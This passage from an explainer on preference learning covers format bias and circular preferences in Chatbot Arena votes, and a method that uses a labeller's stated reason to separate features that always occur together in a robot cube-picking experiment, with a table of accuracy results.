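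The default can be harder to detect because, if people consistently favour a familiar format, the Bradley-Terry model can fit their choices perfectly and include the format in its scores. Some of Chatbot Arena's 19-point preference for headings and lists could come from this default, and checking the model's fit wouldn't reveal it.

Xing shows that Chatbot Arena's votes contain more circular preferences than chance would produce. Either uneven attention or disagreement between voters would explain them, so they are stronger evidence that a single score doesn't fit the votes than that attention is the cause. In a separate dataset of perceptual comparisons, response times gave information about the size of the gap between options that a single choice did not. Recording how long labellers take could therefore help separate close answers from answers that are hard to judge.

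### Asking for reasons

A labeller's stated reason can also help to separate features that always occur together. In the cube experiment, Hwang and colleagues attached a reason to each label: "the cube is larger". Their method converts the robot's movement into a list of numbers φ and the reason into another list ψ, then splits φ into two parts:

φ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder

The first part points in the direction of the reason. Training requires this part to explain the choice and pushes the remainder to score both movements equally. Colour should then have little influence, because it isn't part of the reason. The researchers also trained on a second task, placing the larger cube, which was always blue.

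| Training data and method | Accuracy on picking, same colours | Accuracy on picking, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for picking only | 98% | 54% |
| Labels for both tasks | 95% | 60% |
| Both tasks, with the reason as an extra thing to predict | 94% | 62% |
| Both tasks, with φ split by the reason | 99% | 82% |

These results used 1,000 labels per task. Doubling that number raised the new method's accuracy with swapped colours to 91%, while the other methods tested on both tasks improved only slightly. Reasons were useful even when only a quarter of the labels included them, with accuracy still at 78%.

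In the experiment, software generated both the labels and the reasons, and every reason named the one feature that mattered. People's explanations are less reliable. For example, participants in a study by Keswani and colleagues changed their minds about kidney patients while explaining their choices. Community Alignment includes people's written explanations for some of its labels, so researchers could test the method on those.
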